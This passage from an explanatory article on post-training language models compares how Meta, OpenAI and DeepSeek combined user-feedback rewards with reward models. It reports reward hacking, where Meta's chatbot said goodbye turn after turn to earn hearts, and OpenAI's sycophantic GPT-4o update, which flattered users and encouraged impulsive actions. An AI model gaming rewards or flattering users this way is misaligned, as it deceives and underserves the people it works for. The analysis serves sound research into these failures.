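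Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, so the team oversampled replies with hearts until they made up 10% of the data. This raises the predicted log-odds of every reply by about 4.7, so the predictions can't be read as actual heart rates, but their order shouldn't change. Treating a missing heart as a negative label is a stronger assumption, because users choose when to click.

The classifier predicted the behaviour it was trained on. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of Love Reactions among real users. But it was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

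For policy training, Han and colleagues added this classifier to two reward models trained on expert comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so no reply received all three scores. They kept the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and tried three weights for the love reward. They then tested the resulting policies on users, with at least a million prompts per policy.

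| Weight on the love reward | Love Reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In absolute terms, a 28% increase takes the rate from 0.1% to 0.128%. The smaller increase is barely significant, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 19%. The helpfulness score of the policy with the highest weight dropped by 16%, and its safety score fell too, so the claim in Han and colleagues' introduction that the gains came while maintaining helpfulness and safety doesn't fit this policy well.

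The goodbyes are reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With a weight of 0.3, the policy sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had typed something unclear. Both policies trained on the love reward also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

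The team addressed this by trying a range of weights and preferring the moderate one. They suggest that a better method, which they did not test, might count the love reward only when the helpfulness score is high, much like the rule that worked for Liu and colleagues.

Another Meta team gave user reactions a smaller role. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 generations of models for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from Bradley–Terry models of annotators' comparisons, because annotation gave them control over quality, whereas user signals stayed noisy after extensive filtering. They also built classifiers for hearts, thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs, written feedback and whether the user continued the conversation. Only the thumbs-up and continuation classifiers were reliable enough to use, and the team used them only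 to select examples for supervised fine-tuning. They describe how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

### OpenAI: an update withdrawn within days

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model turned out to be noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

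OpenAI's GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. In what it called an "early assessment", OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed that the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

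This account does not isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, because OpenAI published no weights and no results for a version trained without it. OpenAI still describes the signal as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Adding a new reward can easily weaken an old one, even if the old one's weight doesn't change. Suppose a primary reward has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and developers add an uncorrelated reward with the same standard deviation. The total then has a standard deviation of √2, so dividing by it reduces the primary reward's contribution to each advantage to 71% of what it was. OpenAI didn't disclose whether it used this kind of normalisation, but any limit on how far the policy can move has a broadly similar effect.

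OpenAI's checks before release did not prevent the launch. It had no test for sycophancy, and its other automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small user trial went well. OpenAI's user trials look at thumbs, among other measures, so they partly measure the same signal that the update had added to training. Meta's test had the same weakness, since it measured success by the reaction that the policy had learned to attract.

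### DeepSeek: limiting the exposure

DeepSeek disclosed more about its mixture of feedback than most developers do. In the final stage of training R1, responses to mathematics, programming and logic problems earned rule-based rewards for a correct answer and for the right format, with equal weight. The other prompts were divided into a helpfulness set and a safety set, each with its own reward model. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs judged by DeepSeek-V3, and the safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe. The total reward also included a term for not mixing languages.

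*DeepSeek-R1* limits the influence of preference-based rewards by using them only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. For the same reason, it uses no neural reward models on reasoning problems. It describes no search for the best weights. This approach requires problems with checkable answers for the rest of the training. The helpfulness labels also came from a language model, so the paper provides little evidence about how to combine labels from people.

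### Compared with direct alignment

Using a reward model takes more compute. In NVIDIA's experiments, a DPO run took 16 node-hours on machines with eight H100 GPUs each. REINFORCE took 64, and training the reward model took another 24 on ratings and 8 on comparisons, for a total of 96, six times as much as DPO. Tuning widens the gap for some algorithms. Wang and colleagues tried 6 combinations of settings for DPO and 75 for PPO, which they found more sensitive to its settings. At Meta, a single run used 256 GPUs for one to two days.

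With separate reward models, developers can change the balance between signals without collecting new labels or retraining those models. They can also inspect each score separately, and Meta could use its love classifier to predict how users would react to a model before release. Developers can also weight the losses in direct alignment, but the effect of the weights is harder to predict because each loss saturates at its own rate and may need its own β, as in UNA's runs with scores and binary labels. A joint likelihood could derive some of the weights from the noise in the labels, but the noise doesn't determine how much helpfulness to give up for friendliness. Someone still has to choose, and Liu and colleagues' length experiment shows that the trained policy may not reflect that choice.

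Reward model errors are most dangerous in reinforcement learning, because the policy keeps generating new responses and training reinforces whichever ones the reward model overrates. Direct alignment on a fixed dataset does not generate new responses, but it can shift probability to texts nobody has labelled, and it does not protect against bias in the labels. Meta's users actually left more hearts on goodbyes, so KTO or BCO trained on the same reactions would probably have made goodbyes more likely too. Reinforcement learning made the bias worse by adding goodbyes to conversations that users did not want to end.
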